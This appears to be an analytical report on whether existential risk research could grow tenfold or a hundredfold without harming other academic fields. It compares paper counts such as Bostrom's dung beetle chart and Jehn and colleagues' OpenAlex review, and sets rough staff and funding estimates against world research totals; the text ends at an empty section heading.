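# Whether existential risk research can be scaled up without disrupting the rest of academia

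## What is existential risk research, and what is the dispute about expanding it?

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, the release of an engineered disease, or the loss of control over a highly capable AI system. It draws on philosophy, the natural sciences, computer science and political science. Its researchers work in a few university centres, in non-profit organisations and, more recently, in companies that build AI. They have asked for more money and more colleagues since the field began. One argument for expansion is that the field is too small for its growth to hurt anyone else. Some critics reply that growth would draw talented people away from more valuable work. Others doubt that such a small field could make good use of a sudden increase in money and staff.

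### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorted risks by scope (whether the harm affects a person, a region or everyone) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). An existential risk is global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

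In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept both halves of the definition but referred to humanity's potential for "desirable" development. That word brings in a value judgement, as Bostrom acknowledges. It also makes clear that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Another is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a third is a civilisation that reaches advanced technology but uses it so badly that most of the future's potential good is never realised.

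An asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, is a simple example of an existential risk. Some scholars think that pockets of people would survive such an impact, but a risk counts as existential if nobody can be sure that humanity would survive. Researchers in the field mostly study other risks, though. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom infers that most of the danger in the coming century must come from human activity, above all from technologies that are not yet mature.

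"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the scholarship, finds no single precise definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit, sets it at a tenth of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths. A standard example is a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. One group of climate modellers cited in the review estimates that smoke from burning cities could ruin enough harvests to kill over 2 billion people, though a rival group expects much less smoke. Yet Bostrom's 2002 paper says this war would not be an existential risk, because humanity as a whole could eventually rebuild.

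The distinction between the two terms matters a good deal to a philosopher who cares about the very long run, but researchers blur it in practice. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to the UK Parliament by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, describes their research centre at Cambridge as studying risks of extinction or civilisational collapse, and humanity could survive many such collapses. This report therefore uses "the field" to mean research that its authors present as a study of either kind of risk.

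### Who does the research

Scientists worried about human extinction long before it became a field of research. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study of whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Bostrom suggests that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of human extinction risk.

The first dedicated university centre came sixty years later. In 2005 James Martin, a writer on technology, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which has since closed. *The misfit prodigy*, an account of the institute's origins, describes this seed grant as small.

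Cambridge followed in 2012, when the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, but by its own account CSER then grew quickly to a full-time team of fourteen. *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the national assessment of research, lists staff whom the centre hired from 2015 on, as well as Price and the economist Partha Dasgupta, who both held Cambridge posts before the centre existed.

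Much of the work on AI safety developed outside universities. According to *The role of academia in AI safety*, the early community gathered in independent organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, because its members thought that academia was not ready for the subject. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later hired safety researchers. Many researchers in the field are therefore not competing for university posts, although their employers compete with universities for staff.

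### The case for cheap expansion

The argument that the field could grow at almost no cost to other subjects runs as follows.

1. The subject matters greatly, so that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a lot.
2. Very little work is done on it.
3. A field many times larger would still be a tiny share of the world's research.
4. Expansion would therefore cost other subjects almost nothing.

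The full argument is a reconstruction. Bostrom wrote the first two steps but not the last two. He added in 2013 that funding analysis of a wide range of existential risks may be the most cost-effective way to reduce them. The closest published statements to the last two steps come from CSER's founders. At the centre's launch, Price told the University of Cambridge that "we should be investing a little of our intellectual resources" in making bad outcomes less likely. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2014), which announced a lecture by all three founders, gave their goal as bringing "a fraction of humanity's talents" to bear on long-term survival. Both are requests for a small share, made without an argument that a small share would take nothing from other subjects.

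Bostrom argues for the importance of the subject with a calculation. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Reducing the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save an expected 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. Rees made a similar point when he told Scientific American that CSER would have justified its existence if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one part in a million.

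The calculation depends on counting a life in the far future as equal to one today, which not everyone accepts. Bostrom answers that several other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent extinction, although they may give it a lower priority. A more practical problem is that the calculation puts a value on reducing the risk, and a research paper does that only if it leads somebody to act differently. Bostrom's remark about cost-effectiveness connects research to reducing the risk, but only tentatively, with the word "perhaps".

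In a well-known line, Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* says there is more scholarship on the dung fly than on existential risks. His 2013 paper backed a similar comparison with a count of papers. But both papers acknowledge work on individual risks. A footnote to the 2013 paper grants that much academic literature bears on them, and the 2002 paper calls the literature on nuclear war vast. Bostrom found work on existential risk as such to be rare. Estimates of how much AI safety work exists also depend on what is counted. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* describes the safety work of the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community that funds much of the field, as small even next to a single academic subfield. It then argues that the problem is less neglected than this suggests, because mainstream academic work overlaps with it.

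Nobody spells out why expanding a field with a small share of research would take little from other subjects, but the inference is partly right. If the total amount of research is fixed and a field with share *s* grows to *k* times its size, other subjects together lose (*k* − 1)*s* of the total. With an invented share of one researcher in 100,000, a tenfold expansion would take nine researchers in every 100,000 from other subjects. They would lose fewer if new money paid for some of the growth and brought new people into research.

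That, however, is an average over all subjects, and the losses may not be spread evenly. Moral philosophers and machine-learning researchers are more likely recruits than physicists who study semiconductors. If all of the extra people in the example came from one neighbouring subject that employs one researcher in 1,000, that subject would lose 9 per cent of its staff. The conclusion that expansion takes almost no researchers from other subjects could then be true for academia as a whole but badly wrong for that subject.

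Researchers are also not interchangeable. *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, an essay by a critic of the field, complains of an "immense opportunity cost" because gifted people who might have cured diseases or advanced physics and engineering have instead built careers on frightening thought experiments. The essay doesn't estimate how much the world has lost in this way. But if the field attracts unusually able people, other subjects lose more than its share of posts would suggest.

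### The case that a small field cannot use the money

The second objection leaves the cost to other subjects aside. It can be put in the same form.

1. Useful research needs supervisors, posts, workable methods and questions on which somebody can make progress.
2. A small field has few of these.
3. Money does not produce them quickly.
4. Much of a large increase would therefore be wasted.

This is also a reconstruction, and the best material for it comes from the field's supporters. In 2013, Bostrom complained that academics neglect existential risk and explained why. He wrote that the biggest risks do not suit "plug-and-play scientific research methodologies", and that assessing them depends on unresolved problems, such as how to reason from the fact that humanity has survived so far (if it had died out, nobody would be here to observe that). He called the state of the art "still primitive".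 Twelve years later, ÓhÉigeartaigh still reported deep uncertainty and methodological difficulty, because extinction would take events that are extremely rare or unprecedented. Researchers have no past human extinctions from which to estimate a rate.

Bostrom also foresaw that established disciplines might use extra money to study relatively minor risks with methods they already had, because the more important risks would require an inconvenient change of direction. Money spent that way would still produce papers and jobs, so the field would appear to have grown.

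Qualified researchers may be as scarce as methods. *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, a post that repeats Bostrom's comparison with fresh searches, remarks in passing that more people could perhaps become solid scholars of beetles than of existential risk. That is a guess, but a shortage would tend to sustain itself, because a doctoral student needs a supervisor who knows the subject, and a student who starts this year will not be ready to supervise anyone for several years. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived three years after its founding, which is consistent with a shortage but weak evidence for one, since a new centre has to raise money before it can hire.

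The objection establishes a limit on how fast the field can expand. Supervisors and methods accumulate over time, so a tenfold expansion would strain them far less over thirty years than over three. The objection's weak point is its claim that money cannot produce them quickly. A funder could pay established academics to change subject, or could fund existing work on pandemics and nuclear war, where supervisors and methods are already plentiful.

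### Displacement and absorptive capacity

The two arguments are about different things. The argument that the field can expand with little disruption concerns displacement, meaning the people, money or attention that other subjects lose when one subject grows. The argument against a large increase concerns absorptive capacity, meaning how much extra money and how many extra people a field can put to useful work in a given time.

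Both arguments can therefore be sound. If a foundation offered a field of a hundred researchers enough money to employ a thousand within two years, the nine hundred new posts would barely change the number of researchers worldwide, as the advocates expect. But perhaps only a few dozen people in the field would be experienced enough to guide the newcomers, and many of the newcomers would spend their first years on poorly chosen questions, as the sceptics expect. The small effect on research worldwide does not answer the sceptics' concern about the lack of guidance within the field.

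This kind of waste is limited to the money the field receives. If that amount is trivial compared with the whole research budget, so is the loss, and an advocate who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic may think an increase worthwhile even if most of it is wasted. A sceptic can reply that the same money would have achieved more if it had been released more slowly.

The two quantities also affect each other through hiring. A field short of supervisors can train its own, which takes years and draws little from other subjects, or it can recruit people those subjects have already trained. Cambridge did some recruiting of this kind, and its existential risk researchers included an established economist and a professor of philosophy. One centre's hiring had only a slight effect on economics and philosophy, but a field that tried to grow tenfold in a few years would have to recruit this way far more often,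 mostly from the few subjects closest to its own.

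## How little existential risk research is there?

Both arguments rest on the assumption that the field is small. The usual evidence is a count of papers, but one published search for "human extinction" found fewer than 50 and another found more than 66,000. The searches used different databases in different years, but most of the gap comes from differences in what counted as a match.

Existential risk research can be counted narrowly, as work that uses the field's own vocabulary, such as "human extinction" or "existential risk", or broadly, as all work on hazards such as nuclear war or pandemics, whether or not the researchers were thinking about the end of humanity. Bostrom relies on a narrow count to claim that the subject is neglected, and his critics respond with broad ones.

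### The dung beetle comparison

The best-known count appears in a bar chart titled "Academic prioritisation" in Bostrom's 2013 paper. In August 2012, Bostrom searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, for the phrases "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". He found about 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction, and called it "striking how little academic attention these issues have received" compared with less important topics.

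The chart counts papers with an exact phrase in their title, abstract or keywords, the fields that a standard Scopus search covers. A paper about an engineered plague that could kill everyone would count only if the phrase "human extinction" appeared in one of those fields. The phrase is also narrower than Bostrom's subject, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that scholars of human extinction often discuss existential risk and global catastrophic risk as well, and a paper that used only those terms would be missing from the chart.

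A less studied insect than the beetle would have made the gap look smaller, and an obscure one might have closed it. The chart shows that "human extinction" is a rare phrase in academic writing, but not how many papers a subject of this kind ought to have. In a footnote, Bostrom gives four examples of work on existential risk as such, published between 1996 and 2009, and lists six broader works on global catastrophes.

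In February 2019, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked the comparison with new searches. The author had read the comparison in a Vox article quoting Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's. The post used Google Scholar, which searches the full text of many papers, and counted only results from 2018 onwards. "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" gave 1,830 results and "human extinction" gave 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the extinction search raised its count to 940, and adding terms for asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180.

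Papers on beetles outnumbered papers on existential risk by about four to one when the search used a single phrase for existential risk, but by less than two to one when it also included the field's two other standard terms.

Excluding citation entries reversed the result. These are works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them, and users can filter them out. Without them, the beetle total fell from 1,830 to 1,080, while the longest search for risk papers hardly changed and so returned more results. The reversal depended on that search's extra terms for natural hazards, since the three core phrases alone returned 940 results, still fewer than the beetle total.

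The author read a sample of papers from each search. The beetle papers were all about dung beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk. The search for gamma-ray bursts, for example, had returned unrelated physics. The author concluded that there were still more papers on dung beetles after excluding the irrelevant ones. The post doesn't give the sample size or the share of irrelevant papers, so readers can't calculate a corrected total from it.

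Two other attempts to widen the search also picked up irrelevant papers. Dropping the word "global" from "global catastrophic risk" returned almost as many papers as the search for dung beetles, but insurers use "catastrophic risk" to refer to hurricanes, droughts and other local disasters. Adding "mass extinction" returned more than twice as many papers as the dung beetle search, but nearly all of them were about natural history. According to the post, searches of this kind also miss work outside academia, where governments and others probably spend far more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles.

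### The objection that the terms hide a literature

Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, object to the whole exercise. They repeated Bostrom's search in March 2020, added other words, and also searched JSTOR, an archive mainly of humanities and social science journals.

| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
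| Existential risk | just over 100 | just over 100 |
| Dung beetles | 2,103 | not given |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |

With Bostrom's own search terms, Scopus had 21 papers on dung beetles for every one on human extinction, little changed from at least 18 to 1 in 2012. But there were more than three times as many papers on genocide as on dung beetles, and "extinction" returned more than a thousand times as many as "human extinction". Schuster and Woods point out that the figure for "extinction" is too high, because psychologists also use the word for the fading of a learned response. They say that searches for nuclear war, pandemics or engineered bioweapons also turn up a huge amount of research. In their view, Bostrom finds neglect because he is "too tied to his own selective terms and criteria".

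Schuster and Woods use "criteria" to mean Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes genocide as a local risk because it destroys one people and leaves the rest of humanity alive, so research on genocide doesn't count as research on existential risk. Schuster and Woods reply that the perpetrators of genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, which would fit Bostrom's own wording about permanently curtailing humanity's potential. They also accuse the field itself of neglect, saying its scholars have ignored a large body of work on the history and prevention of genocide, including the responses of Indigenous peoples who survived it.

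The JSTOR figure for "human extinction" is hard to believe, though. If it counted only the exact phrase, half of the JSTOR documents that mention any kind of extinction would contain the phrase "human extinction", and the phrase would be 50% more common than the word "genocide". JSTOR also returned about 600 times as many results for "human extinction" as for "existential risk", while Scopus returned about the same number for both.

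JSTOR probably searched for "human" and "extinction" separately. It searches the full text of articles, and a long article on the extinction of the mammoth will almost certainly contain the word "human". This is an inference, because Schuster and Woods don't say how they entered the phrase. But if it is right, the figure of 66,809 includes many papers on fossils, endangered birds and laboratory rats, so it can't show that scholars have written much about the end of humanity.

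### Work on a hazard and work on its worst form

The objection doesn't depend on the JSTOR figure. There are thousands of papers on genocide and a great many on nuclear war and pandemics, and Bostrom's search would have missed nearly all of them. But they matter here only if they are about existential risk. A doctor who tests a flu vaccine and a biologist who asks whether any virus could kill everyone on Earth both study pandemics, but the biologist has to find out whether isolated groups would escape infection and whether the survivors could feed themselves, neither of which a vaccine trial tests.

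In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues had to draw this line to build a bibliography of the field at CSER, the Cambridge centre. They searched Scopus for many terms, from "existential risk" and "survival of humanity" to "doomsday" and "doom", and included papers whose reference lists contained the more specific terms. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts by hand.

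To qualify, a paper had to deal explicitly with a risk of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe, which the bibliography defines as one that causes roughly 10 million deaths or more. It did not need to use the field's vocabulary. Relevant papers included studies of the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone, but not studies of the geological traces of past impacts. Papers on climate change qualified only if they were about globally catastrophic climate change.

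Most search results fail this kind of test. CSER trained a neural network on the human judgements to sort new search results automatically. In one setting, according to CSER's *Machine Learning* page, the model marked 1,278 publications as relevant, of which about 307 probably were. This estimate is based on the model's performance in an earlier test, which may not carry over exactly. Still, three out of four papers were probably off the subject even after a keyword search and an automatic filter, which suggests that an unfiltered count with broad terms can be far too high.

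Shackelford and colleagues, who created the bibliography, also agree with much of the objection. They write that an "overwhelming volume" of relevant research already exists, because work in artificial intelligence, biosecurity, climate science, ecology and philosophy all bears on existential risk. CSER repeats an earlier bibliography's judgment that the literature on specific risks is "too voluminous to catalogue", and gives this as one reason for covering only works of general interest.

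Schuster and Woods are right that a large literature is useful to people who study existential risk, but a much smaller one addresses existential risk directly, as Bostrom says. Their objection would refute a claim that scholars have ignored nuclear weapons or disease, but Bostrom never made that claim, and he acknowledges in a footnote that scholars have studied both.

The point about genocide works better as a criticism of what existential risk researchers read than as a correction to estimates of the field's size. Most studies of genocide would fail Shackelford and colleagues' test because they deal with the destruction of one people. But genocide scholars may know a good deal about how a regime that meant to rule forever would behave, and permanent tyranny is an existential risk by Bostrom's definition. CSER's list of risks includes totalitarianism, with a note that the bibliography is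 not focusing on it.

### A count of the field's own literature

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the fullest narrow count so far in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. On 3 July 2024, they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, the full text.

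Many of these had nothing to do with the field. "Global catastrophic risk" is a fairly safe search term, because hardly anybody outside the field uses it. "Existential risk" is much less reliable, because authors also use it for threats to a single patient or an industry.

Jehn and colleagues therefore sorted the documents by what they cited. Their method, bibliographic coupling, treats two documents as similar if their reference lists overlap, and gives less weight to shared references that many other documents cite. A program then grouped similar documents into clusters. The team discarded documents that shared at most one reference with the main body, as well as clusters of five or fewer documents. They read the titles and abstracts in the remaining clusters and removed eight clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant. After a closer reading, they removed three more that had very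 few relevant documents, which left 1,105 documents.

The ten surviving clusters cover:

- the foundations of the field
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome human biological limits
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning about risk
- emerging biotechnologies

Artificial intelligence usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's documents, with climate change close behind.

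Annual output grew from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It rose by an average of roughly 23 per cent a year, doubling about every three and a third years. The one clear dip came in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to COVID-19, inside or outside academia.

Some of the growth may reflect a change of vocabulary. "Global catastrophic risk" only came into use in 2008, and a researcher who now uses the term to describe her work on volcanoes might have done the same work earlier without using it. A keyword search can't distinguish her from a new researcher. Jehn and colleagues report a similar upward trend in the bibliography of Shackelford and colleagues, where people had checked each paper by hand. That makes it less likely that stray uses of the phrase explain the growth, but it doesn't show how many of the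 researchers were new.

The trend may not continue either. A commenter on a forum summary of *The state of global catastrophic risk research* wrote that the paper felt "a bit like a requiem to the field", because much of the funding for global catastrophic risk now goes to AI, and organisations that study other risks are running out of money.

### How 3,437 documents fit with 150 a year

At first sight, the total of 3,437 documents doesn't agree with the yearly figures. If output had risen steadily from 10 documents in 2010 to 150 in 2023, those fourteen years would have produced about 1,120 documents with growth by the same number each year, or about 750 with growth by the same percentage. Both are far below the total, even with some allowance for work from before 2010 and the first half of 2024.

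The yearly figures cover only the 1,105 documents in the clusters that survived the sorting. The search originally returned 3,437. Jehn and colleagues excluded about 1,700 of these because they had no link to the main body of references, and later steps removed about 600 more. A field size of 3,437 therefore includes many papers they set aside.

Some of the discarded papers did belong. OpenAlex has incomplete reference lists for some works, and a book that cites unusual sources may share few references with other documents. The team checked the unconnected documents by hand and found introductory books on existential risk, Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of the danger from AI, and several critiques of the field, including Schuster and Woods's.

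There are also errors in the other direction, because a paper can use the term "existential risk" and study something else. Jehn and colleagues report that most studies in the pandemics cluster use the term as a general description of danger, not in Bostrom's sense. In the climate cluster, only two documents discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be. If much of the broad literature doesn't count because it studies hazards rather than their worst forms, then part of the narrow literature shouldn't count either.

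The search missed relevant research that doesn't use the field's terms. Jehn himself led a study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, but it isn't in his own review because it never mentions global catastrophic or existential risk. The count includes few of the climate modellers' studies of nuclear war and food. Nuclear war also has no separate cluster, probably because the people studying it had formed their own community long before the field existed. Most research on asteroids and ecosystem collapse is missing too.

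Academic catalogues also miss work published informally, such as the results that many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI post on websites like the AI Alignment Forum. Jehn and colleagues cite a survey by Kirchner and colleagues, who gathered AI research from a variety of sources and found that only a small fraction had appeared through traditional academic channels.

Some of these errors inflate the count and others reduce it, and nobody has measured their size. From the evidence, the field seems to produce between several dozen and a few hundred academic works a year. Nothing suggests that it produces thousands, unless the count includes work that treats global catastrophe as a side issue or not at all.

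### What each count can support

The narrow counts are the right ones for the field that advocates want to expand. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field's methods, also describes it as relatively small, though much larger than it was ten years before. The 150 papers a year could come from fewer researchers than one might expect, because a small group of authors wrote most of the documents in the foundations and food security clusters.

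The broad counts are more useful for judging how many researchers could move into the field, such as climate scientists who have modelled the effects of nuclear war. Anyone who cites the broad literature to show that supervisors exist must also count what other subjects would lose if those researchers moved.

| Count | Type | Result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Scopus, 2012 | Narrow | Fewer than 50 papers on "human extinction" | Few papers used this exact phrase. It is too narrow to measure the field. |
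| *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, Google Scholar, 2018 to February 2019 | Narrow | 449 results for one phrase, 940 for three | The total depends heavily on the choice of terms, and many results may be irrelevant. |
| Schuster and Woods, Scopus, 2020 | Narrow | 100 papers on "human extinction" | The phrase was still rare eight years after Bostrom's search. |
| Jehn and colleagues, OpenAlex, 2024, before sorting | Narrow | 3,437 documents | This many catalogued documents matched the field's two main terms, including many unrelated uses. |
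| Jehn and colleagues, after sorting | Narrow | 1,105 documents, with more than 150 in 2023 | This is the best available estimate of the field's academic output and growth, with errors in both directions. |
| Shackelford and colleagues, Scopus, first ten months of screening | Broad vocabulary | 10,001 abstracts screened | A wide search produces a large pool to sift. It is not a count of relevant work. |
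| Schuster and Woods, Scopus, 2020 | Broad | 7,166 papers on "genocide" | A large literature on mass killing exists, little of it about the end of humanity. |
| Schuster and Woods, JSTOR, 2020 | Unclear | 66,809 results for "human extinction" | Very little, because the search probably matched the two words separately. |

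## What share of the world's research would a larger field take up?

Jehn and colleagues counted a little over 150 academic works that the field published in 2023. Researchers worldwide published about 3.3 million scientific articles that year, so the field produced roughly 0.0046 per cent of the total. A field a hundred times larger would still produce less than half of one per cent.

But a subject that shrinks because another has grown loses researchers and money, and the number of papers measures those losses only indirectly. The same calculation is harder for staff and spending because statistical agencies don't list existential risk as a subject.

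### How much research the world does

The figure for articles comes from *Discovery* (2026), a report by NCSES, the statistics agency of the US National Science Foundation. It gives 3,285,108 articles for 2023 and 3,525,866 for 2024. The 2023 figure is the better match for Jehn and colleagues' count. The comparison still slightly overstates the field's share, because NCSES counts only journal articles and conference papers in science and engineering, while the catalogue that Jehn and colleagues searched also lists books.

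The best source for the number of researchers is UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science. It estimates that there were 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, as reported in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). With a world population of about 8.1 billion, that makes about 12 million researchers. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their working hours on research count as one researcher.

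*Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M*, published by Science|Business, gives an older UNESCO total of 8.8 million for 2018. Growth at the recent average of 4.4 per cent a year would have raised that to about 10.9 million by 2023, so 12 million may be somewhat too high. Most of these people are not academics in the usual sense. According to Our World in Data, the definition covers companies as well as public bodies, and includes people who manage research projects and students who do research for a master's degree or doctorate.

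The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world may have spent $3.8 trillion on research and development in 2024. NCSES puts the total at $3.48 trillion. Much of the gap probably comes from countries such as Brazil and India, for which the OECD adds nearly $0.4 trillion. Both totals use exchange rates adjusted for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, China's spending would be about half that of the United States instead of slightly above it, and the world total would be at least half a trillion dollars lower.

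In OECD countries, companies do 73 per cent of this research, much of it to develop new drugs, cars and software. The OECD's *Why does the financial sustainability of higher education matter?* puts universities' share at 16 per cent, or about $370 billion of the $2.3 trillion that OECD countries spend. That $370 billion is a better baseline for judging the effect on academia, although it leaves out China's universities.

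### How large the field is now

The available figures for the field's staff and funding are much weaker. *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, written in about 2023 by Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues for Longview Philanthropy, said that "only a few hundred researchers" worked on AI safety and that philanthropists gave such work less than $150 million a year. Longview advises donors to this kind of work, so it has an interest in showing that the work is short of money.

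Neither number is well supported. The footnote to the number of researchers gives funding figures instead of a headcount. It lists Open Philanthropy as by far the largest funder, at around $50 million a year, and two smaller funds that each give less than $10 million. Together they give less than $70 million, so $150 million looks like a cautious upper limit.

The estimate also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which could be larger than all the philanthropic funding. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to NCSES. If 1 per cent of that (an invented share) went to safety, companies' safety spending would be $650 million.

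Moorhouse and colleagues cite an estimate by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor network, that philanthropists spent less than $50 million on nuclear weapons policy work in 2020. Some of that money went to advocacy and diplomacy, and some of the research it funded was not about the end of civilisation.

The two upper limits add up to $200 million a year. This total leaves out spending on pandemics and other risks, and all spending by companies and governments, but it includes some money that didn't pay for research. If "a few hundred" people worked on AI and fewer on everything else, 500 is a reasonable round number for staff. Both figures are rough and about three years old, and today's totals are probably higher.

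These figures are at least consistent with each other. They imply $400,000 per researcher, compared with a world average of about $320,000, and 0.3 papers per researcher, compared with about 0.27.

### Ten times larger and a hundred times larger

The share today is the field's figure divided by the world's:

- **Articles:** 150 ÷ 3,285,108 = 0.0046 per cent
- **Researchers:** 500 ÷ 12,000,000 = 0.0042 per cent
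- **All research spending:** $200 million ÷ $3.8 trillion = 0.0053 per cent
- **University research in OECD countries:** $200 million ÷ $370 billion = 0.054 per cent

Multiplying by ten and by a hundred gives the two enlarged versions.

| Measure | Field today | Ten times larger | A hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles a year | 150 (0.0046%) | 1,500 (0.046%) | 15,000 (0.46%) |
| Researchers | 500 (0.0042%) | 5,000 (0.042%) | 50,000 (0.42%) |
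| Money, as a share of all research spending | $200 million (0.0053%) | $2 billion (0.053%) | $20 billion (0.53%) |
| Money, as a share of university research in OECD countries | $200 million (0.054%) | $2 billion (0.54%) | $20 billion (5.4%) |

These shares are based on a fixed world total, so every extra researcher and dollar comes from another subject. This is the worst case for the average burden on other subjects, but that burden is still tiny for a tenfold expansion. Even if the whole field worked in universities, which it doesn't, about 0.5 per cent of university research money would move into it from other subjects. For a hundredfold expansion, it matters more which total the field is compared with, because 5 per cent of university research is a lot to move into one subject.

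The hundredfold result also depends on the starting figure. Adding the hypothetical $650 million from AI companies would bring the field's budget to $850 million. A hundred times that is $85 billion, or 2.2 per cent of all research spending and nearly a quarter of what universities in OECD countries spend. Anyone who says a hundredfold increase would be harmless is therefore relying on a low estimate of the field's current budget.

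Longview's proposal is close to the tenfold case. Moorhouse and colleagues ask what the richest 1 per cent of people could achieve by giving away a tenth of their income, or 2.5 per cent of their wealth if that is more. They estimate that this would raise an extra $3.5 trillion a year. The cheapest item on their list of uses is increasing philanthropic funding for AI safety tenfold, which they put at $1.5 billion (ten times $150 million). That is 0.04 per cent of the world's research spending, or 2.3 per cent of what US businesses spent on AI research and development in 2023.

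That price covers a single year. The nuclear item on the same list is a $6 billion endowment, meant to quadruple philanthropic spending permanently from a real return of 3 per cent a year. At the same rate of return, a permanent tenfold rise in AI safety funding would need an extra $1.35 billion every year, and so an endowment of about $45 billion. Researchers who leave a secure post to join the field will care a good deal about whether a donor means to fund one year or endow the work permanently.

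### Subjects of similar size

UNESCO has complained that only 0.03 per cent of the world's scientific publications deal with ecological alternatives to plastics, 0.02 per cent with climate-resilient crops and 0.01 per cent with local strategies for reducing disaster risks from climate change. Existential risk research has less than half the share of the smallest of these. If it grew tenfold, it would be about one and a half times the size of the research on alternatives to plastics.

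US universities' yearly spending on visual and performing arts research rose by $234 million between 2010 and 2024, according to Gowder, writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI. That increase exceeds the $200 million assumed here for the whole field of existential risk research.

A tenfold larger field would spend $2 billion, about as much as US universities spent on aerospace engineering or biomedical engineering in 2024 (a little over $2 billion each). That is also more than the US government commits to research in mathematics and statistics, which NCSES put at about $1.2 billion in 2024. Few people think these subjects crowd out the rest of science, but they are established disciplines with their own departments and degrees.

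A field a hundred times larger, however, would have $20 billion. That is three times the $6.6 billion or so that the US government committed in 2024 to the geosciences, atmospheric sciences and ocean sciences, the official category closest to climate science. It is also more than the roughly $17 billion the government committed to the physical sciences.

The comparison is less dramatic when measured in papers. Health sciences account for 22 per cent of the world's articles, or about 780,000 in 2024. If medicine were divided into fifty specialties of equal size, each would publish about as much as existential risk research would at a hundred times its current size.

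A field of 50,000 researchers would be a little over half the size of the research workforce at all Australian universities combined. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Research and Experimental Development, Higher Education Organisations, Australia* puts that workforce at 85,951 person-years in 2024.

### The same calculation with a broad count

All of these results use the narrow count. No agency publishes a total for a broad count either, but government budgets give a rough idea. In 2023, OECD member governments budgeted $87.8 billion for health research and $42.6 billion for energy and environment research, about $130 billion in total (OECD, 2025).

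Most of that money pays for research unrelated to global catastrophe, such as work on cancer and better batteries. A more cautious estimate might count a tenth of it, though that fraction is a guess.

| What counts as the field | Today | Ten times larger | A hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that presents itself as a study of existential or global catastrophic risk | $200 million (0.005%) | $2 billion (0.05%) | $20 billion (0.5%) |
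| A tenth of government health, energy and environment research | $13 billion (0.3%) | $130 billion (3.4%) | $1.3 trillion (34%) |
| All government health, energy and environment research | $130 billion (3.4%) | $1.3 trillion (34%) | $13 trillion (more than three times the world total) |

*Percentages are shares of the world's $3.8 trillion of research spending.*

If the field is defined broadly, a tenfold increase would be a major upheaval and a hundredfold increase would be absurd or impossible. The claim that the field could grow many times over with almost no disruption to the rest of academia is therefore true only if the field is defined narrowly.

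An extra $1.8 billion is a tenfold increase on the narrow count and a rise of about 14 per cent on the cautious broad count, but the cost is the same either way. The broad count shows that "tenfold" makes the proposal sound more radical than it is, but it isn't an argument against expansion. Sums of money and numbers of people are a better basis for the argument than multiples.

### Who would pay, and how quickly

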